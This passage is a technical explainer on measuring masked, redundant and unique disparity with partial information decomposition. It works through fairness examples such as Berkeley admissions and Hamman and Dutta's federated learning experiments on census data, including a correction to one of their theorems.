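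Syn = 0.1187 − 0.0046 ≈ 0.114 bits

About 96% of the local disparity is masked. The results for the examples so far are below, in bits, with Z as the target and equal numbers of men and women.

| Rule | Marginal | Local | Unique | Redundant | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement reaches 70% of all men and 30% of all women | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0 | 0 |
| Interviews for licence holders only (80% of men, 40% of women) | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
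| Balanced XOR advertisement | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Jobs for qualified men only | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.189 |
| 70/30 advertisement | 0.005 | 0.119 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.114 |

As with the causal measure, positive synergy does not prove that an audit would miss the disparity, so an auditor who finds it still has to look at the gaps. Synergy can be positive even when the gap is the same at every level of W. If an employer hires 80% of qualified men, 60% of qualified women, 40% of unqualified men and 20% of unqualified women, the gap is 20 percentage points at both levels and overall, yet the synergy is about 0.006 bits.

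The shortcut also connects the two senses of masked disparity. If W depends only on the latent factors that sex did not shape, then W is independent of sex and the shortcut applies. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* proves a limit on local disparity in this case, which implies that the synergy is at most the causal masked disparity. It can be much smaller. The two designs of the 70/30 advertisement have causal masked disparities of 0.395 and 0.995 bits, but both have a synergy of 0.114 bits.

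### Disagreement over the definition

Bertschinger and colleagues' proposal has many competitors. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best.

Some critics object that the definition preserves only two pairs. With the decision as the target, the calculation for the employer used a population in which all men and no women are qualified, although sex and qualification are independent in the real population. Liardi and colleagues report the criticism that the definition overstates redundancy by creating such correlations. They also note that the betting argument does not hold in more general games, where unique information can depend on more than the two pairs. *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (2017) offers an alternative that accounts for the real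 relationship between the sources.

Van Santen and colleagues compare these definitions with a simpler one based on Hi-Fi, a method for ranking the importance of predictors. This definition counts only the net balance, so if the local disparity is larger than the marginal disparity, the difference is synergy and there is no redundancy. The table shows the synergy in bits for the employer and the two banks under four definitions.

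| Definition | Employer, target Z | Employer, target Ŷ | First bank (sex bias masked) | Second bank (sex bias open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Dependency constraints | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1 | 0 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Williams and Beer | 0.19 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

The two banks have the same marginal disparity, local disparity and I(Z;W), all 1 bit. No formula based only on those three numbers can distinguish the banks, so the Hi-Fi rule misses the masking at the first one. Bertschinger and colleagues' definition gives the correct result for both banks, as does the dependency-constraint measure. This agreement suggests that the objection to fixing only two pairs matters little in these cases.

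A deeper objection is that no definition can have every property that people want. One such property is a chain rule for the target. Mutual information has this property because the information about a person's sex and race is the information about sex plus the information about race given sex. Redundancy does not add up this way in the second bank, where the decision reveals only sex and the branch reveals only race. If the auditor considers sex first and then race, the redundancy is 0 at each step, so the total is 0.

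The auditor can also divide the same four groups differently. The first step is to determine whether a customer belongs to the set of white men and black women. Neither the decision nor the branch alone gives any information about this, so the redundancy is again 0. The second step is to determine which group within the set the customer belongs to. The decision and the branch each give this information completely, so the redundancy is 1 bit. The total has changed from 0 to 1 bit although the groups are the same. Liardi and colleagues prove that the chain rule conflicts with the basic axioms that Williams and Beer proposed for redundancy, even with only two sources.

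The decomposition has 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three and 7,579 for five. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that for three sources, Williams and Beer's axioms are incompatible with the combination of two other requirements. The first is that no part is negative. The second, the identity property, is that if the target is a copy of two sources, their redundancy equals the mutual information between them.

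The proof uses two fair coins and a third variable that records whether they differ. The target is all three variables together. Any two of them determine the third, so the target contains only 2 bits. Each variable shares 1 bit with the other two jointly and nothing with either one separately. The axioms assign each of these three shared bits to a separate part. These parts total 3 bits, so some other part must be negative.

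*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructed two three-source systems with identical parts but different amounts of total information. This makes it hard to argue that the parts decompose the total, since they do not determine it.

Defenders do not dispute these theorems. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), which proved some of them, compares them to the proof that squaring the circle is impossible, because they show which combinations of properties researchers can stop looking for. Liardi and colleagues describe several ways to avoid the inconsistencies. Some measures allow negative parts and interpret them as misinformation. Another option is to let redundancy depend on what the target's values mean, so that relabelling them can change the answer. A third is to define synergy separately from redundancy and drop the requirement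 that the parts add up to the total.

An auditor can avoid much of this trouble by using only two sources. Liardi and colleagues checked 20 properties with an automatic theorem prover and found that, for two sources, accepting Williams and Beer's axioms requires giving up only the chain rule. No existing measure satisfies all of the other 19 properties. The measure by Bertschinger and colleagues comes closest, with 16.

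An auditor can keep to two sources and still account for both branch and qualification by combining them into a single W whose values are pairs of the two. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that adding a variable to W never increases the unique information in the decision, but the result does not separate the contribution of the branch from that of the qualification.

### Conclusions that do not depend on the definition

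The marginal and local disparities involve no choice of definition, and neither does the difference between synergy and redundancy. The equations also limit the synergy itself. It equals the local disparity minus the marginal disparity, plus the redundancy. The redundancy cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed the information that either source carries about Z. So if the local disparity is at least as large as the marginal disparity,

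local − marginal ≤ Syn ≤ local − marginal + the smaller of I(Z;Ŷ) and I(Z;W)

If the local disparity is the smaller of the two, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is unchanged. Van Santen and colleagues prove that these limits hold for every two-source decomposition without negative parts, and they credit the underlying observation to Goodwell and Kumar. The limits do not hold for the measures that allow negative parts.

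The definitions agree most closely when the marginal disparity is near zero, because the upper and lower limits are then close together. This is also when masking is most worrying for auditors. If the marginal disparity is exactly zero, the synergy equals the local disparity under every non-negative definition.

The shortcut fails if the 70/30 advertisement example is changed so that 65% of men and 55% of women are skilled, because sex and skill are then no longer independent. The system now reaches 56% of men and 48% of women, an overall gap of 8 points. The marginal disparity is 0.005 bits, the local disparity is 0.118 bits and I(Z;W) is 0.008 bits. Any non-negative PID definition must still put the synergy between 0.113 and 0.118 bits, so the auditor can report that almost all of the local disparity is masked without choosing a definition. These limits can also be used to check the software,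 because a figure outside them must be an error. However, they assume exact probabilities, and a finite sample adds uncertainty.

A claim that some synergy is present is much weaker. Van Santen and colleagues applied Bertschinger and colleagues' definition to 800 random distributions and found both redundancy and synergy in at least 91% of the distributions of each type. If the local disparity is no larger than the marginal disparity, a positive synergy may be due entirely to the choice of definition. Van Santen and colleagues recommend the term "net synergy" for the part that every non-negative definition must include, and advise researchers who report a larger figure to also give the width of the possible range. They add that a claim about mechanism, such as that two variables act jointly on the target, needs assumptions from outside the data.

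The synergy is most ambiguous for the banks, where the limits allow any value from 0 to 1 bit. This ambiguity comes from treating sex and race as a single attribute. If the auditor takes sex alone as the target, the first bank has a marginal disparity of 0 and a local disparity of 1 bit, so the synergy must be 1 bit. At the second bank, both disparities are 1 bit and the branch is independent of sex, so the synergy must be 0. All four definitions in the table then give these values.

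## Fair overall and unfair at every site

When W is a site, such as a bank branch or university department, figures in bits measure only how much disparity the overall comparison misses. Approval rates show which group each site favours and why the differences disappear in the total.

### The overall gap in two parts

Let r₁(w) and r₀(w) be the approval rates of men and women at site w. Let s₁(w) be the share of all men who apply at that site, and s₀(w) the share of all women. The overall gap is

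gap = Σ s₁(w) r₁(w) − Σ s₀(w) r₀(w)

Now let P(w) be the site's share of the whole population, α the proportion of the population who are men, and D(w) = s₁(w) − s₀(w). Since P(w) = α s₁(w) + (1 − α) s₀(w), a little rearranging gives

s₁(w) = P(w) + (1 − α) D(w)

s₀(w) = P(w) − α D(w)

Substituting these into the overall gap splits it in two:

gap = Σ P(w) [r₁(w) − r₀(w)] + Σ D(w) m(w)

where m(w) = (1 − α) r₁(w) + α r₀(w), a blend of the two approval rates at the site. The first sum is the average within-site gap, weighted by the size of each site. The second is the distribution term, which is positive when men apply disproportionately at the more generous sites. It is zero if men and women divide among the sites in the same proportions. It is also zero if m(w) is the same everywhere, because the differences D(w) add up to zero.

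The overall gap can therefore be zero in two ways even when the sites have gaps. In the first, some sites favour men, others favour women, and the gaps average to zero. The balanced XOR advertisement works like this, with skill levels in place of sites. In the second, the distribution term offsets the average within-site gap, so every site can favour the same group. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants at two branches.

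| Branch | Men approved | Women approved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 of 125 (80%) | 225 of 375 (60%) | +20 |
| South | 150 of 375 (40%) | 25 of 125 (20%) | +20 |
| Both | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0 |

Women do worse than men at both branches, but the overall rates don't show it. The average within-site gap is +20 points. Three quarters of the women apply at North, the more generous branch, and three quarters of the men apply at South, so the distribution term is −20 points and cancels the gap. The marginal disparity is therefore 0, while the local disparity is 0.025 bits, all of it masked.

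This second kind of masking is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. The first kind is not, because the sites do not share a trend.

### The Berkeley admissions

The most famous example of Simpson's paradox comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments, drawing on a 1975 *Science* article by Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell.

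| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | −20 |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | −5 |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | +3 |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | −2 |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | +4 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | −1 |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% | +14 |

(The overall gap is 14 points rather than 15 because the rates before rounding are 44.5% and 30.3%.)

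An auditor who compared only the totals would conclude that the university favoured men. The figures for individual departments give little support for this conclusion. The only large gap, in department A, favours women, and chance could easily produce the gaps in the other five.

Freedman and colleagues compare the sexes fairly by weighting each department's admission rates by its total number of applicants. On that basis men have an admission rate of 39% and women 43%. The difference, −4 points, is the first term of the gap formula. The distribution term must then be +18:

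−4 + 18 = +14 points

About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants.

Berkeley is nearly the opposite of the two-branch bank. The distribution term hides a disadvantage that women face at every branch of the bank, while at Berkeley it creates an overall disadvantage that women do not face in most departments. From the percentages in the table, the marginal disparity at Berkeley is about 0.015 bits and the local disparity is about 0.003 bits, whereas the bank's local disparity is larger than its marginal disparity.

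The weighted comparison takes applicants' choice of department as given. It does not explain why women applied to the more selective departments, so it does not settle whether the university treated women fairly.

### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

Hamman and Dutta study the same conflict between overall and local comparisons in federated learning. Each site trains a shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameters to a server, which combines them. This process repeats until the model performs well enough.

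A bank in such a scheme can measure and reduce disparity only among its own customers, who are the people it will use the model on. A regulator might care about disparity among the customers of all the banks together. Most earlier work on group fairness in federated learning tried to reduce disparity across all sites combined, without checking how this affected disparity within each site.

To relate the two, Hamman and Dutta apply partial information decomposition with the site as W, and name the parts according to their role:

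marginal disparity = unique disparity + redundant disparity

local disparity = unique disparity + masked disparity

Unique disparity counts towards both the overall and the local totals. Redundant disparity counts only towards the overall total, and masked disparity only towards the local one.

Three loan rules isolate the parts. In each there are two banks of equal size, and equal numbers of men and women.

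Both banks have the same mix of men and women, and both approve every man and no woman (Ŷ = Z). The decision reveals a customer's sex completely, whether or not one knows the bank. The disparity is 1 bit both overall and within each bank, and all of it is unique.

**Approve one bank's customers only (Ŷ = W).** Women make up 90% of the customers at the first bank and 10% at the second. The model rejects everyone at the first and approves everyone at the second. Within a bank everybody gets the same decision, so the local disparity is 0. Overall, however, 90% of men and 10% of women get loans. Someone who learns a customer's decision can guess the customer's sex with 90% accuracy, and the marginal disparity is

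I(Z;Ŷ) = 1 − h(0.9) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

All of this is redundant, because the decision reveals nothing about sex that the bank does not.

**One bank approves only men and the other approves only women (Ŷ = Z ⊕ W).** This is the XOR rule again, with both sexes spread evenly over the banks, so the full one bit of local disparity is masked.

| Loan rule | Average within-bank gap | Distribution term | Overall gap | Marginal (bits) | Local (bits) |
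|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men only | +100 | 0 | +100 | 1 | 1 |
| One bank only | 0 | +80 | +80 | 0.531 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average within-bank gap is 0 under the last two rules. Neither bank has a gap under the second rule, but under the XOR rule the gaps are +100 and −100, which cancel out.

An earlier version of the second example, in the review by Dutta and Hamman, shows a weakness of the local measure. In that version, one bank serves only men and approves them all, while the other serves only women and rejects them all. The marginal disparity is 1 bit and the local disparity is 0, so the model counts as locally fair even though neither bank has customers of both sexes to compare.

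Partial segregation has a similar but milder effect, so a lower local disparity in bits does not imply smaller gaps in approval rates. If two banks with the 90/10 split each approved every man and rejected every woman, the gap would be 100 points at both banks and overall. The local disparity would be 0.469 bits, while the marginal disparity would be 1 bit, because knowing a customer's bank is usually enough to guess their sex.

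### What fairness at one level implies for the other

Hamman and Dutta prove four theorems about the two disparities. The first three follow quickly from the equations above and the fact that none of the parts can be negative.

**Theorem 1.** If the redundant disparity is positive, the marginal disparity is positive, even when the local disparity is zero.

*Proof.* If the local disparity is zero, the unique and masked disparities must both be zero, since they add up to it. The marginal disparity then equals the redundant disparity, which is positive.

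Hamman and Dutta give the example of two hospitals, one with mainly white and the other with mainly black patients. Each could treat its own patients equally while the two together still show a racial disparity. Equalising the rates within each hospital removes the first term of the gap formula but can leave the distribution term.

**Theorem 2.** If the masked disparity is positive, the local disparity is positive, even when the marginal disparity is zero.

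*Proof.* If the marginal disparity is zero, the unique and redundant disparities are both zero. The local disparity then equals the masked disparity, which is positive.

This is the theorem that matters most to an auditor, because it rules out inferring fairness at each site from fairness overall.

**Theorem 3.** When the local disparity is zero, the marginal disparity is zero if and only if the redundant disparity is zero. If the sensitive attribute is also independent of the site, both are zero.

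*Proof.* As in Theorem 1, if the local disparity is zero, the marginal and redundant disparities are equal, so one is zero exactly when the other is. The second part holds because the redundancy is zero when Z and W are independent, as in the shortcut for synergy.

The "if and only if" in Theorem 3 adds little, since the two disparities are the same number in this case. The independence condition is more useful, and the gap formula confirms it without any decomposition. If every within-site gap is zero and men and women divide among the sites in the same proportions, both terms of the formula are zero.

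A bank cannot easily change who its customers are, however, so Hamman and Dutta look for a condition that the model itself could meet. An obvious candidate is to approve the same share of customers at every site, which makes the decision independent of the site. On its own this does not guarantee zero redundancy, because two independent sources can still carry redundant information, as sex and qualification did about the decision in the example of jobs for qualified men. Hamman and Dutta prove that equal approval rates are enough if the masked disparity is also zero. The proof uses the symmetry of interaction information, which lets the three variables trade places:

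redundant − masked = I(Ŷ;W) − I(Ŷ;W|Z)

If the masked disparity and I(Ŷ;W) are both zero, the redundant disparity equals −I(Ŷ;W|Z), which cannot be positive. The redundant disparity cannot be negative either, so it is zero.

A locally fair model has no masked disparity, so equal approval rates across sites ensure overall fairness as well. If men and women have the same approval rate at each site, and all sites have the same rate, then men and women have the same rate overall. Requiring equal rates across sites may reduce accuracy, because if customers at one bank repay more often, the model's approvals cannot fully reflect that difference.

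### The condition in Theorem 4

Hamman and Dutta's fourth theorem states that local disparity "will always be less than" global disparity if and only if the masked disparity is zero. As written, this is wrong in both directions. The exact relation is the one behind interaction information:

local − marginal = masked − redundant

The local disparity is therefore no greater than the marginal disparity if and only if the masked disparity is no greater than the redundant disparity. The same equivalence holds with strict inequalities.

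The error is slight in one direction. If the masked disparity is zero, the local disparity equals the unique disparity, which in the published proof is said to be less than the sum of the unique and redundant disparities. That is true only if the redundant disparity is positive. In the paper's first example, where both banks approve only men, the masked disparity is zero and the local disparity equals that sum. Replacing "less than" with "no greater than" corrects this direction of the proof.

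The other direction, for which the paper gives no argument, fails outright. A positive masked disparity does not stop the local disparity from being the smaller of the two. Hamman and Dutta's own experiments with census data contain a counterexample, from a run in which women made up 10% of the records at one of two sites. The results, in bits, were:

| Unique | Redundant | Masked | Local | Global |
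|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000 | 0.0342 | 0.0262 | 0.0262 | 0.0342 |

The local disparity is entirely masked, but it is smaller than the global disparity because the redundant part is larger than the masked part. Six of the other seven runs in the same series also have a positive masked disparity and a local disparity smaller than the global one.

Berkeley is another counterexample, and it can be checked by hand. Hamman and Dutta use Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, so the unique disparity cannot exceed the local disparity of any hypothetical population with the same tables of sex against decision and sex against department. In one such population, the same men and women apply to the same departments, but each department admits both sexes at a single rate. Department A admits about 61% of its applicants, department C admits about 38%, and the other four keep their actual overall rates.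 This university still admits 44.5% of men and 30.3% of women, but its local disparity is zero, so Berkeley's unique disparity is zero too.

The real Berkeley figures therefore break down into about 0.015 bits of redundant disparity and 0.003 bits of masked disparity. Most of the masked part comes from department A, where a 20-point gap in favour of women does not show in the totals, which favour men. "Masked" is therefore a reasonable term, even though the local disparity is much smaller.

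A corrected theorem would say that the local disparity lies entirely within the marginal disparity if and only if the masked disparity is zero. Hamman and Dutta's sufficient condition still holds. The masked disparity is zero if, among people who received the same decision, the site gives no further information about the sensitive attribute, that is, if I(Z;W|Ŷ) = 0. This quantity is the sum of the site's unique information and the masked disparity, so both must be zero when it is.

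The original theorem would also be nearly true under the Hi-Fi definition, which gives zero synergy whenever the local disparity is the smaller of the two, but that definition failed to detect the sex bias at the four-branch bank.

Disparities can still be masked when the local disparity is smaller than the marginal one. A large overall gap can hide opposite gaps at different sites, and an auditor who stops after explaining the overall gap will not find them.

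### Two senses of masked disparity compared

So far, this section has used the statistical sense of masked disparity. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* defines the causal sense as I(Z;Ŷ|U) − I(Z;Ŷ), where U is all the latent factors that sex did not shape. If W is U, the two are identical, because the shortcut for independent variables then gives the same formula for the synergy. They also agree when W leaves out some of U, as long as W depends only on U and Z and W together determine the decision, because the rest of U then has no further effect on it. The XOR loan rule meets these conditions if a customer's sex had no influence on which bank they use, and both senses then give 1 bit.

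If these conditions fail, the two senses can disagree completely. In the cases below, Z and the latent factors are independent fair coin flips, and the marginal disparity is always 0.

| Decision | What the auditor uses as W | Synergy (bits) | Causal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z ⊕ U | U | 1 | 1 |
| Z ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₂ | U₁ | 0 | 1 |
| Z ⊕ U | Z and U together | 0 | 1 |
| U | Z ⊕ U | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, W is only one of the mask's two parts. Suppose U₁ is the branch and U₂ is whether the customer has a steady income. At each branch, the bank approves men with one income status and women with the other, and the second branch reverses the pattern of the first. Changing any customer's sex would reverse the decision. But men and women have equal approval rates at every branch, so an auditor who splits the records by branch alone finds no disparity. Splitting them by both branch and income would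 reveal the whole bit.

In the third row, W contains too much information. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* describes a single feature, such as a postcode, whose separate digits encode the sensitive attribute and an unrelated factor. Each full code then belongs to only one group, so Z doesn't vary within any level of W. The local disparity is therefore zero, and so is the synergy. An auditor would have to suspect this structure in advance and treat the digits as separate variables.

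The last row, by contrast, has synergy but no causal influence on the decision. Suppose a bank approves every customer with a steady income and nobody else, and that sex has no effect on income. The bank sends men with a steady income and women without one to its first branch, and everyone else to its second. The first branch then approves all of its men and none of its women, and the second does the reverse. The records match those of the XOR loan rule exactly, but if a customer's sex had been different, their branch would have changed and the decision would not.

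The last row also shows that checking that W is independent of Z is not enough to make the two senses agree. In that example the branches have equal numbers of men and women, so W passes the check even though sex helped determine each person's branch. The auditor needs W to depend only on U. A local disparity above the marginal one then proves causal masking, as noted earlier. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* also proves the converse, that wherever there is causal masking, some variable that depends only on U reveals it, because U itself is such a variable.

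The theorem does not guarantee that the auditor has recorded such a variable or could recognise it. To recognise one at a bank, the auditor would have to find out how customers came to be at their branches. The branch can serve as W in the causal sense if customers went to the nearest one and sex did not affect where they lived, but not if staff or software used sex to assign them.

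## What the federated learning experiments found

Because the loan rules in their theorems are invented, Hamman and Dutta also trained real models and measured each kind of disparity in the results. They used Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census. The model uses details such as occupation, education and marital status to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The sensitive attribute is sex, and a third of the people in the dataset are women.

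The Adult dataset isn't divided into sites, so Hamman and Dutta split its records between two simulated ones. The shared model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each round of federated averaging, each site trained the model for two passes through its own records, and the server then averaged the two sets of parameters.

### The same records divided in three ways

In the even split, records went to the two sites at random, so both had the same mix of men and women. In the uneven split, 90% of the people at one site were women and 90% at the other were men. In the XOR split, one site got the men who earn more than $50,000 and the women who earn less, and the other site got everyone else. The results, in bits, were:

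| Split | Marginal | Local | Unique | Redundant | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.0359 | 0.0359 | 0.0359 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven | 0.0431 | 0.0014 | 0 | 0.0431 | 0.0014 |
| XOR | 0.0317 | 0.1761 | 0 | 0.0317 | 0.1761 |

Each split produced mainly the kind of disparity that the theory predicts. The XOR result depends little on the choice of definition, because the limits on synergy put the masked disparity between 0.144 and 0.176 bits under any non-negative decomposition.

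This model would still look unfair overall, because its marginal disparity is nearly as large as in the even split, where nothing is masked. For scale, *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of 22.6 percentage points between men and women after federated averaging on the same dataset. An auditor of the XOR split would probably find an overall gap, but would miss that the gaps at the sites were much larger.

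### Turning the pattern up and down

Hamman and Dutta next varied the strength of the XOR pattern by starting with the fully sorted records and shuffling some of them between the sites. They describe the result with a "synergy level" from 0 to 1.

| Synergy level | Marginal (bits) | Local (bits) | Masked (bits) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0373 | 0.0402 | 0.0063 | 85.12% |
| 0.25 | 0.0419 | 0.0486 | 0.0178 | 85.54% |
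| 0.5 | 0.0335 | 0.0536 | 0.0410 | 85.24% |
| 0.75 | 0.0366 | 0.0932 | 0.0909 | 85.26% |
| 1 | 0.0149 | 0.1644 | 0.1644 | 84.30% |

The masked disparity grows 26-fold while accuracy barely moves, so somebody who monitored only accuracy would have no warning.

The levels themselves need care. Hamman and Dutta define the synergy level as the probability that the true label Y matches the XOR of sex and site:

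λ = P(Y = Z ⊕ W)

Under this definition, a level of 0 would mean that the label never matches, which is also a perfect XOR pattern with the names of the two sites swapped. Random shuffling between two equal sites gives a level of about 0.5. Levels of 0.25 and 0.75 would be equally strong patterns, but their masked disparities in the table are 0.0178 and 0.0909 bits. The published levels seem to reflect how much of the sorting survived the shuffling, so they are best read as an ordering.

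In a second discrepancy, Hamman and Dutta give the XOR split a level of 0.9 in their first comparison but report I(Z;W) as 0.2409 bits, exactly the value at level 1 in the later series. Since I(Z;W) depends only on how the records are divided, the two experiments probably used the same split. If so, two runs of one experiment gave local disparities of 0.1761 and 0.1644 bits and marginal disparities of 0.0317 and 0.0149 bits. The tables give no range over repeated runs, and differences of 0.01 or 0.02 bits should carry little weight.

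### A fairness penalty at each site

To imitate banks that each try to reduce disparity among their own customers, Hamman and Dutta had each site add a penalty for unequal treatment of men and women in its own records:

site's loss = prediction loss + 0.1 × fairness loss

| Split | Local, before → after (bits) | Marginal, before → after (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.0359 → 0.0062 | 0.0359 → 0.0062 |
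| Uneven | 0.0014 → 0.0110 | 0.0431 → 0.0626 |
| XOR | 0.1761 → 0.0935 | 0.0317 → 0.0418 |

In the even split, the penalty removed more than four fifths of the disparity at both levels. It made disparities worse in the uneven split. In the XOR split, the local disparity fell by 47% and the marginal disparity rose by about a third, so the published table's caption is only half right to describe disparities there as worse. The masked part fell by half, from 0.1761 to 0.0882 bits. A regulator who looked only at the marginal disparity would think that the penalty had made the XOR split less fair, even though customers at individual sites would be better off as measured by local disparity.

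The increase in local disparity in the uneven split may also look large because the starting figure of 0.0014 bits was unusually low. In another run, with men and women divided about as unevenly, the local disparity was 0.0185 bits without any penalty.

### How much the sorting explains

The XOR split sorts people into sites by sex and income, which the model predicts. At the first site every man is a high earner and no woman is, and at the second site the reverse is true. Any model that predicts income well will therefore favour men at the first site and women at the second.

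A hypothetical model shows how far this goes. *Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance* (2025) reports that about 32% of white men and 12% of white women in Adult are high earners. Apply those rates to everybody, and suppose that the model labels 60% of high earners and 8% of low earners as "high", whatever their sex. It then produces these shares of "high" predictions:

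| Site | Men | Women | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 8% | +52 |
| Second | 8% | 60% | −52 |
| Both | 24.6% | 14.2% | +10.4 |

This model has an accuracy of 84%, a local disparity of 0.163 bits and a marginal disparity of 0.011 bits. The trained network at synergy level 1 had an accuracy of 84.3%, a local disparity of 0.164 bits and a marginal disparity of 0.015 bits. A model that treats men and women with the same income the same way would thus give almost the same results as the trained network.

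The experiment confirms that the decomposition detects opposite gaps when they exist. It gives no evidence that training creates these gaps, or that the network treated men and women with the same pay differently. This is like the case of the bank that used sex and income to assign customers to branches but not to decide on their loans.

In the series that supplied the counterexample to their fourth theorem, Hamman and Dutta divided the records by sex alone, and here the word "masked" can mislead. They made the two sites equal in size and varied the share of women at one of them from 10% to 66%. When the share was 50%, the results in bits were:

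| Marginal | Local | Unique | Redundant | Masked | I(Ŷ;W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0413 | 0.0368 | 0.0023 | 0.0390 | 0.0345 | 0.0045 |

By this account, 94% of the local disparity is masked. The redundant disparity minus the masked disparity equals I(Ŷ;W) − I(Ŷ;W|Z), which gives a way to check whether anything cancelled. The difference here is 0.0390 − 0.0345 = 0.0045 bits. I(Ŷ;W) is also 0.0045 bits, so I(Ŷ;W|Z) is zero to within rounding. This means that men received favourable predictions at the same rate at both sites, and so did women. The gap between the sexes was therefore the same at each site as it was overall, and an ordinary audit would have detected all of it. The same check gives the same result for the other runs in the series. At synergy level 1, by contrast, I(Ŷ;W|Z) is about 0.17 bits, because each sex fared very differently at the two sites.

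Experiments with five and ten sites gave similar results. With five sites, Hamman and Dutta struggled to produce purely redundant or purely masked disparity because of the proportions of high and low earners in the data.

### The best accuracy under two fairness limits

A federation that wants low disparity both overall and at each site needs to know what that will cost in accuracy. Hamman and Dutta calculate an upper limit with an optimisation problem that they call the Accuracy and Global-Local Fairness Optimality Problem (AGLFOP):

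minimise P(Ŷ ≠ Y), subject to I(Z;Ŷ) ≤ ε_g and I(Z;Ŷ|W) ≤ ε_l

The program holds fixed the number of men and women with each true label at each site and searches over every possible way of assigning predictions to them. The error rate is linear in the unknown probabilities and both disparities are convex in them, so the problem is convex and a solver can find the true optimum. The program needs only counts from each site, not individual records. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* likewise proves that, for a broad class of fairness measures, summary statistics from the sites are enough to calculate the overall figure.

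When the limits are zero, simple cases can be solved by hand. If a share a of some group should be approved and the model approves a share r, it must be wrong about at least |r − a| of the group. Now suppose that each of the three loan rules from the previous section happens to be the correct decision, so that the customers it approves are exactly those who would repay. The highest possible accuracies are:

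| Customers who would repay | Overall limit only | Site limit only | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One bank's customers only | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| XOR | 100% | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, 90% of men and 10% of women would repay. If the model approves half of each sex, it misclassifies 40% of people, and no other shared approval rate does better. In the XOR row, the perfect model already has equal overall approval rates, so the overall limit doesn't reduce accuracy. The site limit halves accuracy, because at each bank everyone of one sex would repay and no one of the other would.

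Hamman and Dutta find the same pattern when they plot the trade-offs. Where disparity is unique, both limits reduce accuracy. Where it is redundant, the overall limit causes most of the loss in accuracy, and where it is masked, the local limit does. One of their cases uses synthetic data with two numerical features, and the sign of the first determines the sensitive attribute. When men and women are split unevenly between the sites and both limits are zero, no model can exceed 64% accuracy on these data.

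These ceilings are optimistic because the program can use the true label when it assigns predictions, so without fairness limits the ceiling is always 100%. For Adult, Hamman and Dutta therefore consider only predictions that could be derived from those of a network they had already trained.

A ceiling can also show that a fairness limit is a poor goal. In the fully sorted Adult records, most people at the first site are low-earning women and most at the second are low-earning men. When the local limit is set to zero, the unrestricted program does best by predicting a low income for everyone, which is about 75% accurate but useless to a lender.

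Duan and colleagues developed a similar program that handles more than two outcomes and limits gaps in rates rather than quantities measured in bits. They simplify it to a linear program and use the solution to adjust the predictions of a model the sites have already trained. They also report results for data that divide naturally into sites.

### Sites that researchers did not invent

Naturally divided data are uncommon in this field. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) found that 33 of 48 studies used the Adult dataset. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) found that most studies take a dataset built for ordinary machine learning and split it into artificial sites, and that only one group-fairness study was motivated by real federated data and also tested its method on them.

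Newer methods can control both local and overall disparity, and their results on constructed splits of the data agree with the theory. *FedFACT* (2025) lets the user set a separate limit for each, and tighter local limits reduced accuracy on the Adult and COMPAS data. *LoGoFair* (2025) found that local and overall disparity moved closer together as the sites' data became more alike.

The most common natural division is by American state. Duan and colleagues used census records from 50 states to predict whether a person has public health insurance. Among people who do, they compared the shares of white and non-white people whom the model identified correctly. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

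| Method | Average gap within states | Overall gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 10.3 | 6.2 | 77.8% |
| FairFed, an existing method for overall fairness | 9.1 | 0.3 | 76.4% |
| Duan and colleagues, overall limit only | 16.3 | 0.1 | 76.6% |
| Duan and colleagues, state limits only | 4.8 | 2.0 | 76.5% |
| Duan and colleagues, both limits | 4.1 | 0.1 | 76.4% |

Masking occurred here even though nobody had sorted the sites to produce it. FairFed almost eliminated the overall gap but left the average gap within states nearly unchanged. Limiting the overall gap in Duan and colleagues' own program made the gaps within states 58% larger than under plain federated averaging. The program can adjust predictions separately for each race in each state, and an overall limit does not require any one state's gap to be small.

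Duan and colleagues do not calculate synergy, but the overall gap of 0.1 points means there is almost no marginal disparity among the people compared, so nearly all of the local disparity is masked under any non-negative definition. The averages do not show whether some states favoured white people and others non-white people, or whether an uneven distribution of the two groups across states offset gaps in one direction. Chance also inflates the average, particularly in states with few non-white residents.

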